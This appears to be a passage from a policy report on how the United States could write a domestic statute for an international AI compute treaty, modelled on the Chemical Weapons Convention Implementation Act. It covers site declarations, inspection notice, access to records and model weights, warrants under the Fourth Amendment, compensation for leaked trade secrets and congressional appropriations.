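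On 8 May 2000 the department announced that the OPCW had received the industry declarations (Bureau of Industry and Security, *U.S. Submits Information for Chemical Weapons Convention*, 2000). Inspectors completed their first visit to an American industrial site that month, according to the bureau's later review, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006).

Congress passed the statute almost eighteen months after the convention entered into force, and the executive branch then took about as long again to get an inspection under way. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Issues Chemical Industry Regulation* (2000) blames disputes between agencies for much of this. One dispute was over which agency would lead, according to Jonathan Tucker's *The Chemical Weapons Convention: Has It Enhanced U.S. Security?* (2001).

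In June 1999 American diplomats told the other members that an industry declaration was unlikely before early 2000. Leslie-Anne Levy (1999), in *Clinton's Record On Chemical And Biological Arms Control*, concluded that the delay left the United States in violation of the treaty. The Arms Control Association used the milder term "technical" non-compliance. The OPCW moved some of the inspections it had scheduled in the United States for 1999 to other countries. European countries, which had received close to 60 per cent of industry inspections in 1998, refused to accept more until the United States complied. Iran was also late with its declarations, and Tucker wrote that Washington was in no position to criticise it.

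The government could open its own sites without the statute. Within months of the convention's entry into force, inspectors were continuously monitoring the plants in Utah and on Johnston Atoll where the United States was destroying its chemical weapons, and only private industry stayed closed to them. For AI, access to private industry matters more than access to government sites, and the timetable would be tighter. The MIRI draft gives states 120 days to move their larger chip clusters into declared facilities, and a delay as long as the chemical one would overrun that deadline by more than two and a half years.

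### Declaring the sites

Congress made the State Department the national authority, the office that deals with the inspecting body and coordinates the other departments. No OPCW inspection may take place in the United States without the department's authorisation. An operator can therefore call an American office if someone arrives claiming to be an inspector.

The Act also provides for regulations on declarations. Anyone who produces, processes, consumes, imports or exports a chemical covered by the convention, or proposes to, must keep records, permit access to them and submit reports. These reports matter more than the visits. By February 2006 the United States had more than 640 plant sites subject to declaration, but inspectors had made only 67 visits in almost six years. For about 90% of declared sites, the OPCW had only the company's reports and whatever other governments knew.

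An equivalent duty for AI would cover the location of each site, its operator and its chips. The words "proposes to" could also require a developer to report a large training run before starting it. Accuracy would need attention, because the Bureau of Industry and Security found that chemical companies sometimes based declarations on accounting data such as sales instead of actual production, most often when staff at a distant head office filled in the forms. A cloud company could make the same mistake by reporting the chip-hours it billed, which may differ from the number its machines ran.

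Congress exempted mixtures from reporting and routine inspections if they contain less than 10 per cent of a chemical on the convention's second list, or less than 80 per cent of one on its third list, where the chemicals have wider commercial uses. Tucker named the limits on which plants must report as one of three American exemptions that undermined the treaty. A similar exemption for small data centres could leave room for banned training. If Congress exempted clusters of up to 1,000 H100 chips, well above the MIRI draft's limit of 16, the largest exempt cluster would reach the banned 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in less than twelve days at the draft's assumed speed.

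The boundary of a site can also cause disputes. According to Tucker, American officials drew the perimeter of chemical plants so narrowly that inspectors could not verify the absence of banned chemicals. He added that the companies, unlike the officials, were generally willing to compromise. The OPCW responded with repeated inspections at the same sites. The Commerce Department's 2006 review describes these early disputes as differences of interpretation that have been resolved through orientation tours and guidance on where a plant begins and ends. A data centre campus poses the same problem, because one training run can use several halls, or several campuses joined by fibre-optic cable. If the law treated each hall as a separate site, a developer could keep every hall below the threshold.

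### Notice and entry

Before an inspection begins, the national authority must give written notice to the owner of the premises and to the operator, occupant or agent in charge. For a routine inspection, it must do so within six hours of hearing from the OPCW, or as soon as possible after that. For a challenge inspection, it chooses when to give notice. If it cannot reach any of these people, it may post the notice at the site. The notice must include the type of inspection, the basis for selecting the site, the start time, the period covered and the inspectors' names and titles. Before a challenge inspection, the company also receives the evidence or reasons that the requesting state supplied. On arrival, the head of the inspection team and the accompanying federal employees must show their credentials.

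Six hours would be a quarter of the time that Article X allows for the whole process. The list of recipients is also too short for AI. A developer that rents the chips may be neither the owner nor the operator, so its training run could be inspected without anyone having to tell the developer. But an early notice with the evidence attached would warn a guilty developer, who can delete a log much faster than a chemical company can dismantle a reactor. Notice would be safer if it came with an immediate duty to preserve records.

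The Act is written for temporary visits. Officials must start and finish each inspection with reasonable promptness, although one notice covers every entry during the stated period. The MIRI draft allows resident inspectors and permanently installed cameras, which would be hard to fit within that wording, so Congress would need to authorise them separately.

### What inspectors may look at

The U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* allows an inspection to extend to everything within the premises that bears on compliance, unless a warrant or an agreement for the particular site provides otherwise. It lists records, files, papers, processes, controls, structures and vehicles. The limit "within the premises" suits data centres poorly, because an operator may store its logs in another state. Chemical regulators faced the same problem when plants moved their files onto computers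 elsewhere. Their regulations require companies to have access to the supporting records during an inspection, even if they keep those records off site.

Congress then excluded several kinds of data from inspection "unless required by the Convention": financial, pricing, personnel, research and patent data, sales and marketing data other than shipment records, and data that companies keep to comply with environmental or workplace safety rules. This hardly hinders inspectors at a chemical plant, because they can compare the quantities in the tanks with the declaration without learning what the company's scientists plan to make next.

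In an AI inspection, the exclusion of research data would cover the material inspectors most need to see. The training code, the training data and the records of earlier experiments are all arguably research data, and the MIRI draft requires states to hand over the code and data before a supervised run. Invoices would also help inspectors learn who rented the chips and for how long, but they are financial or sales data. The saving phrase would solve the problem only if the AI agreement listed what inspectors may see. If the agreement promised only "the access necessary for verification", a company could argue that it did not require any particular file, and the 24 hours could run out during the argument.

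Dropping the exclusions altogether would be the opposite error. Code and data can reveal a developer's most valuable methods, and much of that detail would be irrelevant to checking the size of a training run. Managed access, which lets inspectors verify compliance without seeing unrelated secrets, is a better fit. At chemical plants, American officials and company staff plan the inspectors' route and cover sensitive equipment. A data centre could let an automated tool read a developer's code and report only whether the code uses a forbidden technique, provided both sides trusted the tool.

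The chemical rule also exempts people and vehicles entering the site from checks, as well as staff and their personal cars as they leave. It still allows checks on departing trucks, which makes sense for drums of chemicals, but a storage drive that holds a large model can fit in an employee's pocket. Article X, in contrast, would let officials inspect people and vehicles leaving before a challenge inspection.

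Showing something to a foreign inspector may also break export law. One set of American export regulations has an exception for data that companies disclose to OPCW inspectors during an inspection. The stricter set for military technology has no such exception, so the State Department must approve the disclosure. If an AI statute required a company to open its files but left the export rules unchanged, the company could face conflicting legal duties.

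### Samples, logs and model weights

The director of the national authority may require a company to provide samples, and the company decides who takes the samples. No sample may go to a laboratory outside the United States. Smithson acknowledged that inspectors bring their own analytical equipment and would rarely need a foreign laboratory, but she thought that when they did, its detailed analysis might be crucial to determining whether a country had cheated.

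The nearest AI equivalents of chemical samples are copies of logs, samples of training data and the model's weights, which are its internal numbers. The argument for keeping samples in the country is stronger for AI, because anyone with a full copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, while a foreign laboratory that receives a few grams of a chemical does not also get the factory that made it. The MIRI draft is even stricter than the Act and bars inspectors from taking data or storage devices out of the building.

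But such a rule would complicate compute accounting. To re-run declared jobs, inspectors would need machines inside the country, or inside the building, that the operator could not tamper with and that could not leak the developer's data to the inspectors' home governments. Someone would also have to supply enough chips to repeat parts of a large run. Summaries of logs carry less risk than weights, so a statute could let inspectors send approved measurements abroad while the full records stayed in the United States. The "blinding" software used in chemical inspections, which limits what an analysis of a sample can reveal, is a partial model.

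Whatever rule Congress chose, it should expect China to adopt the same one. American analysts would then have to work in China, on equipment that had passed through Chinese customs.

### Refusals and leaks

The Act makes it unlawful to wilfully refuse entry or inspection, or to disrupt, delay or otherwise impede an inspection that it authorises. But owners and operators may withhold consent "for any reason or no reason", in which case the government must get a warrant. Together, the two clauses seem to mean that an operator may withhold consent at first but commits an offence by refusing entry once a court has authorised the inspection.

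In an AI statute, a ban on "impeding" an inspection would probably cover wiping a log or moving a job to another site after notice arrived. After *Bond*, Congress would be safer listing such acts explicitly. The penalties would also need to be much larger than those in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act, which caps the civil penalty at $100,000 per violation even for possessing or using a chemical weapon, though offenders can also go to prison. That is the price of about three H100s, and a developer with a model worth billions might simply pay it.

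Congress also barred the government from making a federal contract or benefit conditional on waiving a constitutional right for purposes related to the convention. Critics feared that this would hinder routine inspections, according to the Congressional Research Service. If an AI statute copied the clause, the government could not require a developer to consent to treaty inspections in advance as a condition of buying its models, and would have to rely on voluntary consent or the courts.

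In return for accepting inspections, companies received unusually strong protection against leaks. A company that loses a trade secret through an inspector's actions can seek compensation from the United States, which may not claim sovereign immunity. The company must give a year's notice before suing for a taking of its property, and the government must use that year to seek redress by diplomatic and other means. If the company presents enough evidence in court to support its claim, the government must disprove it. The government can then try to recover the money abroad. It must impose sanctions for at least ten years on the inspector responsible and on any foreign company that knowingly helped. If a foreign government encouraged the leak, sanctions last at least five years, though the president can waive these for national security reasons.

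Some supporters of the convention thought that the burden of proof was too light and would invite unfounded claims. That concern would be greater with AI, because a single claim could be for billions of dollars. The courts must consider, among other things, whether the same technology emerged elsewhere a reasonable time after the inspection. AI competitors often reach similar results within months, so this would be poor evidence of theft, but an aggrieved developer would surely offer it.

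### The president's power to refuse

The convention lets states object to individual inspectors. When deciding whether to object, the president must under the Act give great weight to a reasonable belief that a person has taken part in terrorism, has committed what would be a felony under American law, or would pose a risk to the country's security or "economic well-being". No court may review the objection. Few people can audit a training run, and many of them have worked for AI developers. A president could plausibly call almost any expert from a rival country an economic risk, and could stop inspections without formally refusing them by rejecting every inspector proposed.

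Another clause in the U.S. Code lets the president deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States after determining that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests. The convention has no such exception. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council vote within twelve hours to stop it. Levy wrote that the American clause directly contradicts the duty to accept these inspections.

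Critics thought the example would spread. Smithson warned before the Act passed that other countries would exploit any loophole Congress created, and by 2001 Tucker reported that India and Russia had taken steps to copy the exemptions. He argued that if Iran refused an inspection on the same grounds, the United States would have little basis to object.

Defenders of the concessions could reply that the United States would not have joined without them. The evidence supports this for the sample rule, which was one of 28 conditions that the U.S. Senate (1997) attached to its consent. Before ratification, the president had to certify that no sample would go to a foreign laboratory. The treaty passed with only seven votes more than it needed.

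The argument is weaker for the veto, which came in the implementing bill rather than in the 28 conditions. The Senate passed that bill a month after it had approved the treaty. Tucker describes the legislation as part of a deal between the Clinton administration and Senate leaders to secure ratification, so the promise of a veto may have won some votes. But Levy noted that the White House did not fight the exemptions. The Senate had also voted down five other proposed conditions and still approved the treaty. Perhaps the veto could have been defeated too, had the administration tried to remove it.

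The practical damage from the exemptions is hard to measure. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first four years, so no president had one to block. By early 2006 inspectors had taken samples at industrial sites only twice, both times outside the United States and at the host country's request. The exemptions may still have done harm, since states have less reason to request an inspection that they expect the host to refuse.

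In an AI agreement, the sample rule would be the easier concession to defend, because inspectors can work around a limit on where copies go. A general veto would do much more damage. Most of the declared chemical plants supplied ordinary products such as medicines, inks and pesticides, and a president would have struggled to call them vital to national security. But governments increasingly treat the largest AI training sites as strategic assets, so the veto could cover nearly every site worth inspecting. Under the MIRI draft, the United States could already block a challenge inspection in the executive council, so a second veto at home would mainly threaten routine access. Article X has no national veto, and senators would probably demand one, though they might settle for a narrower power, limited to classified work and tied to a duty to prove compliance in some other way.

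### A checklist for an AI statute

A bill based on the 1998 Act, with the changes that AI requires, would need at least these clauses:

- Operators must declare every site above the agreement's threshold, including its location, owner, power supply and chips, and keep the declaration up to date. Developers must report large training runs before they start.
- Buildings that work together as one cluster count as one site. A named American agency may change the thresholds by regulation, within limits that Congress sets.
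- One department serves as the national authority, and temporary rules apply from the day the agreement enters into force until the permanent ones are ready.
- Owners, operators and developers must admit authorised inspectors and allow them to install and maintain monitoring equipment. The duty covers resident inspectors as well as short visits.
- The national authority sends written notice to all three within a fixed number of hours. From that moment nobody may delete or move relevant logs, code or weights.
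- Inspectors may examine relevant records wherever the company stores them, and the company must provide staff who can retrieve them.
- The statute lists the research data that inspectors may check and the managed access rules that apply. It protects everything else.
- Full copies of weights and training data stay in the country. Inspectors may re-run jobs on trusted machines there and send approved results to the inspecting body.
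- Export law permits the disclosures that the statute requires.
- American officers may check people and vehicles leaving a site before a challenge inspection.
- Obstruction is an offence, with penalties that rise with the value of the computing involved.
- Companies can claim compensation for leaked secrets, and officials may not use what they learn for unrelated purposes.
- The president must object to inspectors when their names go on the approved list, not when they arrive. Any refusal of an inspection needs written reasons, prompt notice to Congress and the inspecting body, and an alternative way to show compliance.

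## When can a US court authorise entry over an operator's objection?

Congress can order an operator to admit inspectors, but the operator is still protected by the Fourth Amendment, which allows warrants only on "probable cause". If the company running the Texas data centre refuses entry, American officials will usually need a judge's order to bring inspectors in. For a routine visit, they would have to show that the site was on the declared list and that nobody had singled it out. For a challenge inspection, they would need evidence that someone had broken the law, and a foreign government's accusation might not be enough.

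### Why a business may turn an inspector away

The modern rules date from 1967, when the Supreme Court held in *Camara v. Municipal Court* that a San Francisco tenant had the right to refuse housing inspectors entry to his home without a warrant. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained the concern in *Johnson v. Smith* (2024), a ruling on dog kennels that reviews this line of cases. Without a warrant, an occupant cannot know whether the law requires the inspection, how far the inspector may go or whether the inspector has proper authority.

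But the Court allowed a judge to authorise an inspection even if inspectors did not suspect a violation in a particular building, as long as the inspection met reasonable general standards, based for example on the time since the last visit or the type of building. Such an order is called an administrative warrant. In a companion case, *See v. City of Seattle*, the Court applied the same principles to a commercial warehouse whose owner had refused a fire inspection.

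In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the government argued that workplace safety inspectors should not need a warrant. An inspector had asked to see the working areas of an electrical and plumbing business, without a complaint or a warrant, and the manager had refused. The government said that a business could hide its violations while officials went to court. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, noting that a judge can issue a warrant *ex parte*, meaning without hearing the other side, so inspectors can return unannounced. The justices also expected most businesses to consent. They said a warrant would show the owner that the inspection followed a plan with "specific neutral criteria" rather than the inspector's own discretion.

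Demands for records have a similar safeguard. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer on demand, and an owner who refused risked arrest on the spot and six months in jail. The Supreme Court struck the rule down in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) because owners had no opportunity for "precompliance review", in which a neutral decision-maker considers an objection before any penalty applies. To allow for this review, an officer can issue an administrative subpoena, which is usually a short form and does not require probable cause. If the hotel objects, an administrative law judge can rule on the objection, and police who reasonably suspect tampering can guard the register in the meantime.

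An AI agency could use subpoenas in the same way to obtain logs, invoices and chip inventories. Guarding the evidence would be harder, because an employee in another city can delete a log. Guarding the records also would not stop the computers, so a large site could finish a forbidden run during a one-day dispute. Congress would need to separately authorise temporary orders to pause suspect runs.

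### The two warrants in the chemical weapons statute

Congress wrote these principles into the 1998 chemical weapons act, in section 6725 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code. Officials must first ask the owner, operator, occupant or agent in charge for consent. That person may refuse for any reason or none, and the government can then go to a judge. The hearing is *ex parte* unless the government requests otherwise, so the company normally has no chance to argue before the judge decides.

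For a routine inspection, the government needs an administrative warrant. The judge must "promptly issue" it if a sworn statement shows that the convention is in force for the United States and that the site is legally required to report data and is subject to routine inspection. The statement must also give the inspection's purpose, the areas and documents it covers, and its earliest and latest times.

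The government must then show that the inspecting body chose the site by the convention's procedures, but not that the company did anything wrong. For chemicals on the third list, a computer or similar method selects plants at random, weighted by geography and by what the inspectors know about each site. For more dangerous chemicals, the inspecting body considers the risk the chemical and the plant pose. The judge also checks annual limits. A plant in the second or third group must not already have had more than one routine inspection that year, and the less dangerous groups share a limit of 20 visits across the country.

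A challenge inspection without consent requires a criminal search warrant. The government must show probable cause under oath and describe the place and the things it wants to seize. It also gives the judge the requesting state's evidence or reasons, and any other evidence that someone has violated the American statute. A warrant for an AI inspection would likewise need probable cause under domestic law, so evidence that the United States had broken its treaty promises would not be enough. If Congress promised inspections but never made forbidden training runs illegal, there would be no offence to base the warrant on.

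### What a routine AI warrant would require

Routine access would therefore depend on a law requiring operators to declare their sites. Without one, officials would have no complete list to choose from and no easy way to show a judge that their choice was neutral. An agency that chose a data centre because of a newspaper article or a rival company's complaint would have the kind of discretion that troubled the justices in *Barlow's*.

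The largest training sites may be few enough for inspectors to visit all of them on a fixed schedule, and then nobody would have to choose which to inspect. Federal law already requires inspectors to visit every underground mine at least four times a year. But at the MIRI draft's threshold of 16 H100s, the list could include universities and small companies, and a random draw weighted by the number of chips at each site would make more sense. The inspecting body would have to tell the judge how it chose the sites. If it used secret intelligence to choose them, the government could not honestly swear that the selection was routine.

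The warrants suit temporary visits, like the rest of the 1998 act, because each has a closing date. A resident inspector or a fixed camera would need the operator's continuing consent, a series of renewed warrants or an exception to the warrant requirement. Congress could authorise longer warrants, but a court might doubt that a search lasting years was limited in scope.

Criminal penalties create another difficulty, as an immigration case in Texas shows. On 7 May 2025 the government asked a federal court for an administrative warrant that would let immigration agents search locked rooms at a business and seize people without lawful status. It also wanted to investigate whether the business had a practice of hiring unauthorised workers. Magistrate Judge Andrew Edison refused on 27 May, according to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy. The government relied on a 1981 appeals court ruling that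 had allowed such a warrant, but at that time employers faced no penalties for hiring unauthorised workers. Since 1986 they have faced civil and criminal penalties, so Edison considered the proposed search "inherently criminal". He also found the request too broad and held that an administrative warrant could not authorise seizing people. He rejected a second, similar application on 9 June.

An AI developer could use this reasoning to argue that a routine inspection is really a criminal search. Challenge inspections need a domestic offence, but if Congress creates one, it could weaken the case for administrative warrants. The objection is probably manageable, because Edison's ruling does not bind other courts and the Supreme Court has upheld inspections under laws that carry criminal penalties. The facts also differ. The agents in Texas were looking for particular kinds of offenders, whereas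 a routine AI inspector would compare a declaration with the machines at a neutrally selected site.

*Harmonizing the Chemical Weapons Convention with the United States Constitution* (Stockton, Kellman and Tanzman 1992), a report for the Defense Nuclear Agency, recommended that prosecutors not use evidence gathered in treaty inspections. Applied to AI, this would make routine visits look less like police work. But if an inspector found a forbidden run, it might be harder to convict the people responsible, although officials could still stop the run and report it to the inspecting body.

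### When the evidence comes from a foreign government

The most detailed constitutional attack on challenge inspections came while Congress was still debating the chemical weapons bill. In *Challenging Challenge Inspections*, Hersey and Ventura (1998) analysed a version introduced in April 1997. It would have required courts to issue a warrant for any inspection, including a challenge inspection, once officials showed that the treaty was in force, that the site was subject to the inspection, that they had followed the procedures and that they would behave reasonably. Hersey and Ventura argued that this did not satisfy the Fourth Amendment for inspections of private businesses with no close connection to chemical weapons.

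Their argument starts with *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), in which the Supreme Court told judges to weigh all the circumstances when deciding whether a tip establishes probable cause. Two important factors are the informant's reliability and how the informant got the information. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that requests an inspection must explain its concern, but it need not identify its source or prove the allegation. An American judge might therefore be unable to assess either factor. A warrant must also describe the target precisely, but a request may name a factory without saying which rooms or files matter.

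Hersey and Ventura then considered whether the government could avoid having to show probable cause. They thought an administrative warrant would fail because a challenge inspection targets one site instead of following a general plan and is far more intrusive than a housing inspection. They also rejected the "special needs" exception, which the Supreme Court had used to uphold a search of a student's purse and drug tests for railway workers. Courts had applied it to people and their belongings, not to whole businesses. The government also could not easily claim that warrants were impractical, since the convention gives the host 24 to 108 hours to provide access.

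Hersey and Ventura were not persuaded that national security would justify entry without a warrant either. In 1972 the Supreme Court had required a warrant for surveillance of domestic organisations, even though the government invoked national security. Some lower courts had allowed warrantless surveillance, but mainly electronic surveillance of foreign powers and their agents. Hersey and Ventura warned that a broader exception would let officials avoid judges whenever they claimed the stakes were high enough. A government trying to stop dangerous AI would surely make such a claim, but its lawyers would have little precedent for entering an American company's data centre on that basis.

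Congress met much of this criticism when it required probable cause for challenge inspections in the final act. That protects the owner, but if the evidence is too weak, the judge must refuse entry, and the United States may be unable to provide the access it promised. The convention's detailed rules partly allow for this by letting a host take account of constitutional limits on searches when it grants access, but the host must then make every reasonable effort to show compliance in another way. An AI treaty would benefit from a similar clause, since Article X simply gives the host 24 hours.

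Hersey and Ventura probably went too far in assuming that officials would have little beyond the foreign allegation. The U.S. Code lets the government add its own evidence, and the tip in *Gates* was an anonymous letter whose details police had corroborated. American investigators could likewise check a foreign accusation against electricity bills, chip shipments and interviews with staff.

How well this worked would depend on the alleged violation. Failing to declare a cluster would itself be an offence, so officials would only need good evidence that the chips were there. The electricity use of 100,000 H100s would be hard to explain as anything else, but sixteen draw about 11 kilowatts, which could go unnoticed in an office building's electricity bill. A forbidden run at a declared site would be harder to establish, because the chips are already declared and their power use does not reliably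 show what they are computing. The best evidence there would often be an employee's first-hand account, so the whistleblower protections in Article X could determine whether officials get a warrant.

Secret intelligence would be less useful. A judge can examine sensitive evidence in private and seal the file, but needs enough information to decide whether the source is credible. China would have little reason to tell an American judge how it had learned about activity inside an American developer, especially if it had used espionage. A special US court can approve secret searches for foreign intelligence, but only against foreign powers and their agents, and an ordinary American developer is neither.

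The 24-hour deadline would make this harder. Judges can handle urgent warrant applications by telephone, but checking a foreign tip could take days or weeks. A government that wanted to keep its promise would need to start investigating when the executive council first received the allegation, rather than wait for the vote.

### Could frontier AI count as "closely regulated"?

Some businesses have so little expectation of privacy that officials may inspect them without a warrant. If frontier AI were treated as one of them, officials would no longer need a warrant when an operator refused entry. The Supreme Court had recognised only four such industries by 2015: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards.

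*New York v. Burger* (1987) sets the modern test for warrantless inspections of closely regulated businesses. Police asked a junkyard owner for his licence and vehicle records, and he had neither. They checked identification numbers in the yard and found stolen vehicles and parts. The Court upheld the search. It found that junkyards were closely regulated, then applied three conditions. The government must have a substantial interest behind the regulation, warrantless inspections must be necessary to achieve it, and the law must limit inspections clearly enough to replace the protection of a warrant.

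To decide whether an industry is closely regulated, the Tenth Circuit considers four factors: the history of warrantless inspections, the extent and intrusiveness of the rules, the practice in other jurisdictions and the danger to the public if the industry were unregulated. The first factor would weigh against treating AI as closely regulated. Supporters of inspections would cite *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the mining case, in which the Supreme Court observed that strictly requiring such a history would give absurd results for a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power. The comparison with nuclear power would be a serious argument if Congress found that training certain models could cause a catastrophe and built a detailed system of licences, reports and safety rules around that finding, because developers who entered the business afterwards would know what to expect.

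Opponents would reply that the exception is narrow and that Congress cannot create it just by ordering inspections. The Tenth Circuit read *Patel* to mean that other parts of the regulatory system, not the inspection rule itself, must already have reduced the owner's expectation of privacy. General rules on wages, building safety or taxes do little to reduce it, because almost every business must follow them. Opponents could also dispute that training a model is dangerous, since training is computing and most of the harm would come from what the model did later.

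The parties would also dispute how to define the industry. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in Texas, considered a rule requiring charter fishing boats to carry devices that report their location to the government. It refused to treat charter boats as part of the wider fishing industry and found that they were not closely regulated. A Texas data-centre operator could similarly argue that its business is renting out computers, and that only its customer is in the business of frontier AI. The case also suggests that automatic monitoring could count as a search, because the court thought the location devices appeared to be one even though no inspector came aboard.

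A recent Kansas case shows how uncertain the boundary is. A couple who ran a kennel for hunting dogs challenged a law that allowed surprise inspections without a warrant. The Tenth Circuit revived their case in 2024. It counted only nine states with comparable inspections of boarding or training kennels, compared with 38 states that had laws similar to the one in *Burger*. After a trial, Judge Kathryn Vratil ruled for the couple in June 2025 (*Johnson v. Smith*, 2025, on animallaw.info). She found that 34 years of regulation was too short a history and that kennels were not inherently dangerous.

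Vratil also found the warrantless searches unnecessary. Kansas had been able to seek administrative warrants since 2012 but had never done so for a routine inspection, and no boarding or training kennel had refused a routine visit since 2018. According to Farm Journal's *Warrantless Searches of Private Homesteads by State Officials Ruled Unconstitutional*, she worried that the state's logic could make any industry count as closely regulated. Hawkins points out in *A new federal ruling may reshape how Kansas conducts inspections* that initial visits, responses to complaints and inspections under a warrant can continue despite her order.

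New York City won a very different case in April 2026. Wheely, a ride-hailing company, had challenged rules that require it to report the time, driver and location of its trips. Judge Colleen McMahon rejected the challenge, according to Bloomberg Law's *NYC Defeats Privacy Challenge to Ride-Share Trip-Reporting Rules* (2026). According to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which opposes the ruling, she relied on the breadth of the city's regulation, from vehicle inspections and background checks to contracts with drivers, and accepted that the trade posed risks to the public.

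The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects that the number of rules has never been enough, and that many of them resemble those for other licensed businesses. Wheely (2026) argues in its appeal that its trade is not "intrinsically dangerous". The appeal was pending in July 2026 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Wheely USA Inc. v. New York*, 2026).

The appeal matters for AI because Wheely is challenging a requirement to hand over data continuously, rather than a visit. McMahon also held that the company could get precompliance review by suing the city in state court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce responds that this review is meaningless when a regulation requires companies to hand over every record indefinitely, because there is no particular request to contest. A rule that required a developer to send its chip-use records continuously to an agency could face the same objection. If the city wins on appeal,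 that kind of monitoring will be easier to defend, at least in a heavily regulated industry.

Even if AI counted as a closely regulated industry, warrantless inspections would have to meet the other conditions in *Burger*. Developers can delete or move evidence quickly, which supports the argument that requiring warrants would defeat the purpose of inspection. But the Tenth Circuit expects evidence from experience that *ex parte* warrants are inadequate, and a new inspection system would have none. Challenge inspections would face another problem, because the Supreme Court said in *Dewey* that warrantless visits may be objectionable if they are so rare or unpredictable that an owner does not really expect them. A permanent inspector at every large training site would be much more intrusive but easier to defend on this point, because the operator would know exactly what the law required.

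The exception might not allow inspectors to enter by force either. In a 1970 case where federal agents had broken into a caterer's liquor store without a warrant, the Supreme Court accepted that Congress could authorise warrantless inspections of the liquor trade, but found that it had not authorised force. The statute only let the government fine an owner who refused entry. Under the mining law, officials can also ask a court for an injunction against an operator who keeps them out. An AI statute would need a similar provision in addition to fines.

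Treating a licence as consent would also be risky. Under Kansas law, anyone who accepted a kennel licence had agreed to inspections, and Vratil's order stopped the state from making boarding and training kennels give up their Fourth Amendment rights in this way. Stockton thought the government could probably require its contractors and licensees to sign such waivers if the waivers were rationally related to its interests. That advice may still hold for a company doing classified work, but it is weaker for one that only needs permission to operate.

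A court would probably not treat frontier AI as closely regulated when the first inspection statute took effect. The argument for doing so could become much stronger after some years of detailed regulation, particularly if many states or other countries adopted similar rules. Congress would do better to provide for warrants from the start and keep a record of refusals and destroyed evidence. If warrants proved too slow, that record would be the best support for a later law allowing inspections without them.

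### Who pays if an inspector leaks a secret?

A valid warrant makes the entry lawful but leaves open who bears the loss if an inspector passes a training method to a competitor. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a dispute over pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. Government disclosure can therefore be a taking, especially if the government had promised confidentiality. The Court was less willing to find a taking for data that Monsanto submitted after the law set out how officials might use and disclose it.

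Stockton suggested using this principle by warning regulated companies that treaty inspections might reveal their secrets. Such a warning could reduce the government's liability but probably not remove it, because a developer that knows inspectors will read its code has not accepted the risk that one of them will sell it. The parties could also dispute whether the United States took anything if a foreign inspector leaked the secret against its wishes. Stockton regarded the international organisation's inspections as actions of the United States for constitutional purposes, which would help the developer.

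Ordinary lawsuits would be a poor substitute. Hersey and Ventura found a serious obstacle to suing each of the possible defendants under the 1997 bill. Foreign states generally have immunity in American courts. The convention gives inspectors immunity for their official acts, and only the head of the inspecting body can waive it. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows some claims over negligence by federal employees, but it excludes many decisions that involve official discretion, and an international inspector is not normally a federal employee.

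The final chemical weapons act waived sovereign immunity, which was important because it gave companies a defendant that they could sue and that could pay. If inspectors leaked a model's weights, the developer would still have its own copy, so a court would have to estimate the value of the developer's lost lead over competitors. Congress could cap damages under the statute, but not the compensation that the Constitution requires for a taking.

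A reliable right to compensation would also help inspections go ahead. In *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), the Supreme Court indicated that courts should not ordinarily block a government action as a taking if the owner can obtain compensation afterwards. A developer's fear for its trade secrets would then be a weaker reason for an emergency order against a visit, though the developer could still ask a judge to stop an unconstitutional search. The 1997 bill would have banned such orders, as Tanzman had proposed. Hersey and Ventura thought the ban was unconstitutional, because money paid later cannot restore privacy and the bill offered no adequate alternative. Congress left the ban out of the warrant provisions it enacted, so an AI agency working to a 24-hour deadline should expect to defend its warrant in court the same day.

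## Which agencies would carry out inspections, and who would pay?

Officials would have to apply for each warrant, serve it and accompany the inspectors through the building. In the United States, these officials would come from several federal departments. Congress would have to approve the money for their work and for the country's share of the inspecting body's budget, even if a treaty committed the United States to both expenses.

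### Why a treaty cannot spend money

Under the Constitution's Appropriations Clause, money may leave the Treasury only "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law". Both houses of Congress must pass an appropriation, so the president and the Senate cannot create one by ratifying a treaty. The Antideficiency Act forbids officials to spend money that Congress has not provided, or to commit the government to spending it, and makes it a crime to do so knowingly.

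The purchase of Alaska shows how the need for an appropriation can delay a treaty payment. An 1867 treaty required the United States to pay Russia $7.2 million within ten months of exchanging ratifications. American troops took possession that October, but the House of Representatives did not vote for the money until July 1868, almost three months after the deadline. The Senate made the requirement explicit when it consented to the chemical weapons treaty. One of its 28 conditions barred payments under the treaty without both statutory authorisation and an appropriation, and another capped annual American dues at $25 million, adjusted for inflation.

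An authorisation sets up a programme and may name a sum that Congress intends to spend on it. The agency can't spend anything until Congress passes an appropriation, and the two amounts can differ greatly. For example, in June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, to fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests advanced models. The bill would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office. But the funding package before Congress that January allowed CAISI at most $10 million, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The same package set aside at least $55 million for existing AI measurement work at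 CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

Congress can also fund an office that no statute has established, as it has done with CAISI. Authorisation is therefore not essential for funding, but it gives an agency a stronger claim to money and makes the agency harder for a later administration to close.

Congress funds most agencies for one fiscal year at a time, starting on 1 October. When it misses that date, it usually passes a temporary measure that continues existing programmes and generally forbids new ones. An AI agreement that entered into force in November could then have no money for inspections until the following spring. If Congress does not pass even a temporary measure, agencies have to close, as several did on 31 January 2026. During a shutdown, officials may keep working in emergencies that threaten life or property. The government could argue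 that a challenge inspection meets that test, but this would be harder to argue for a routine visit. Other countries would not have to accept a shutdown as an excuse.

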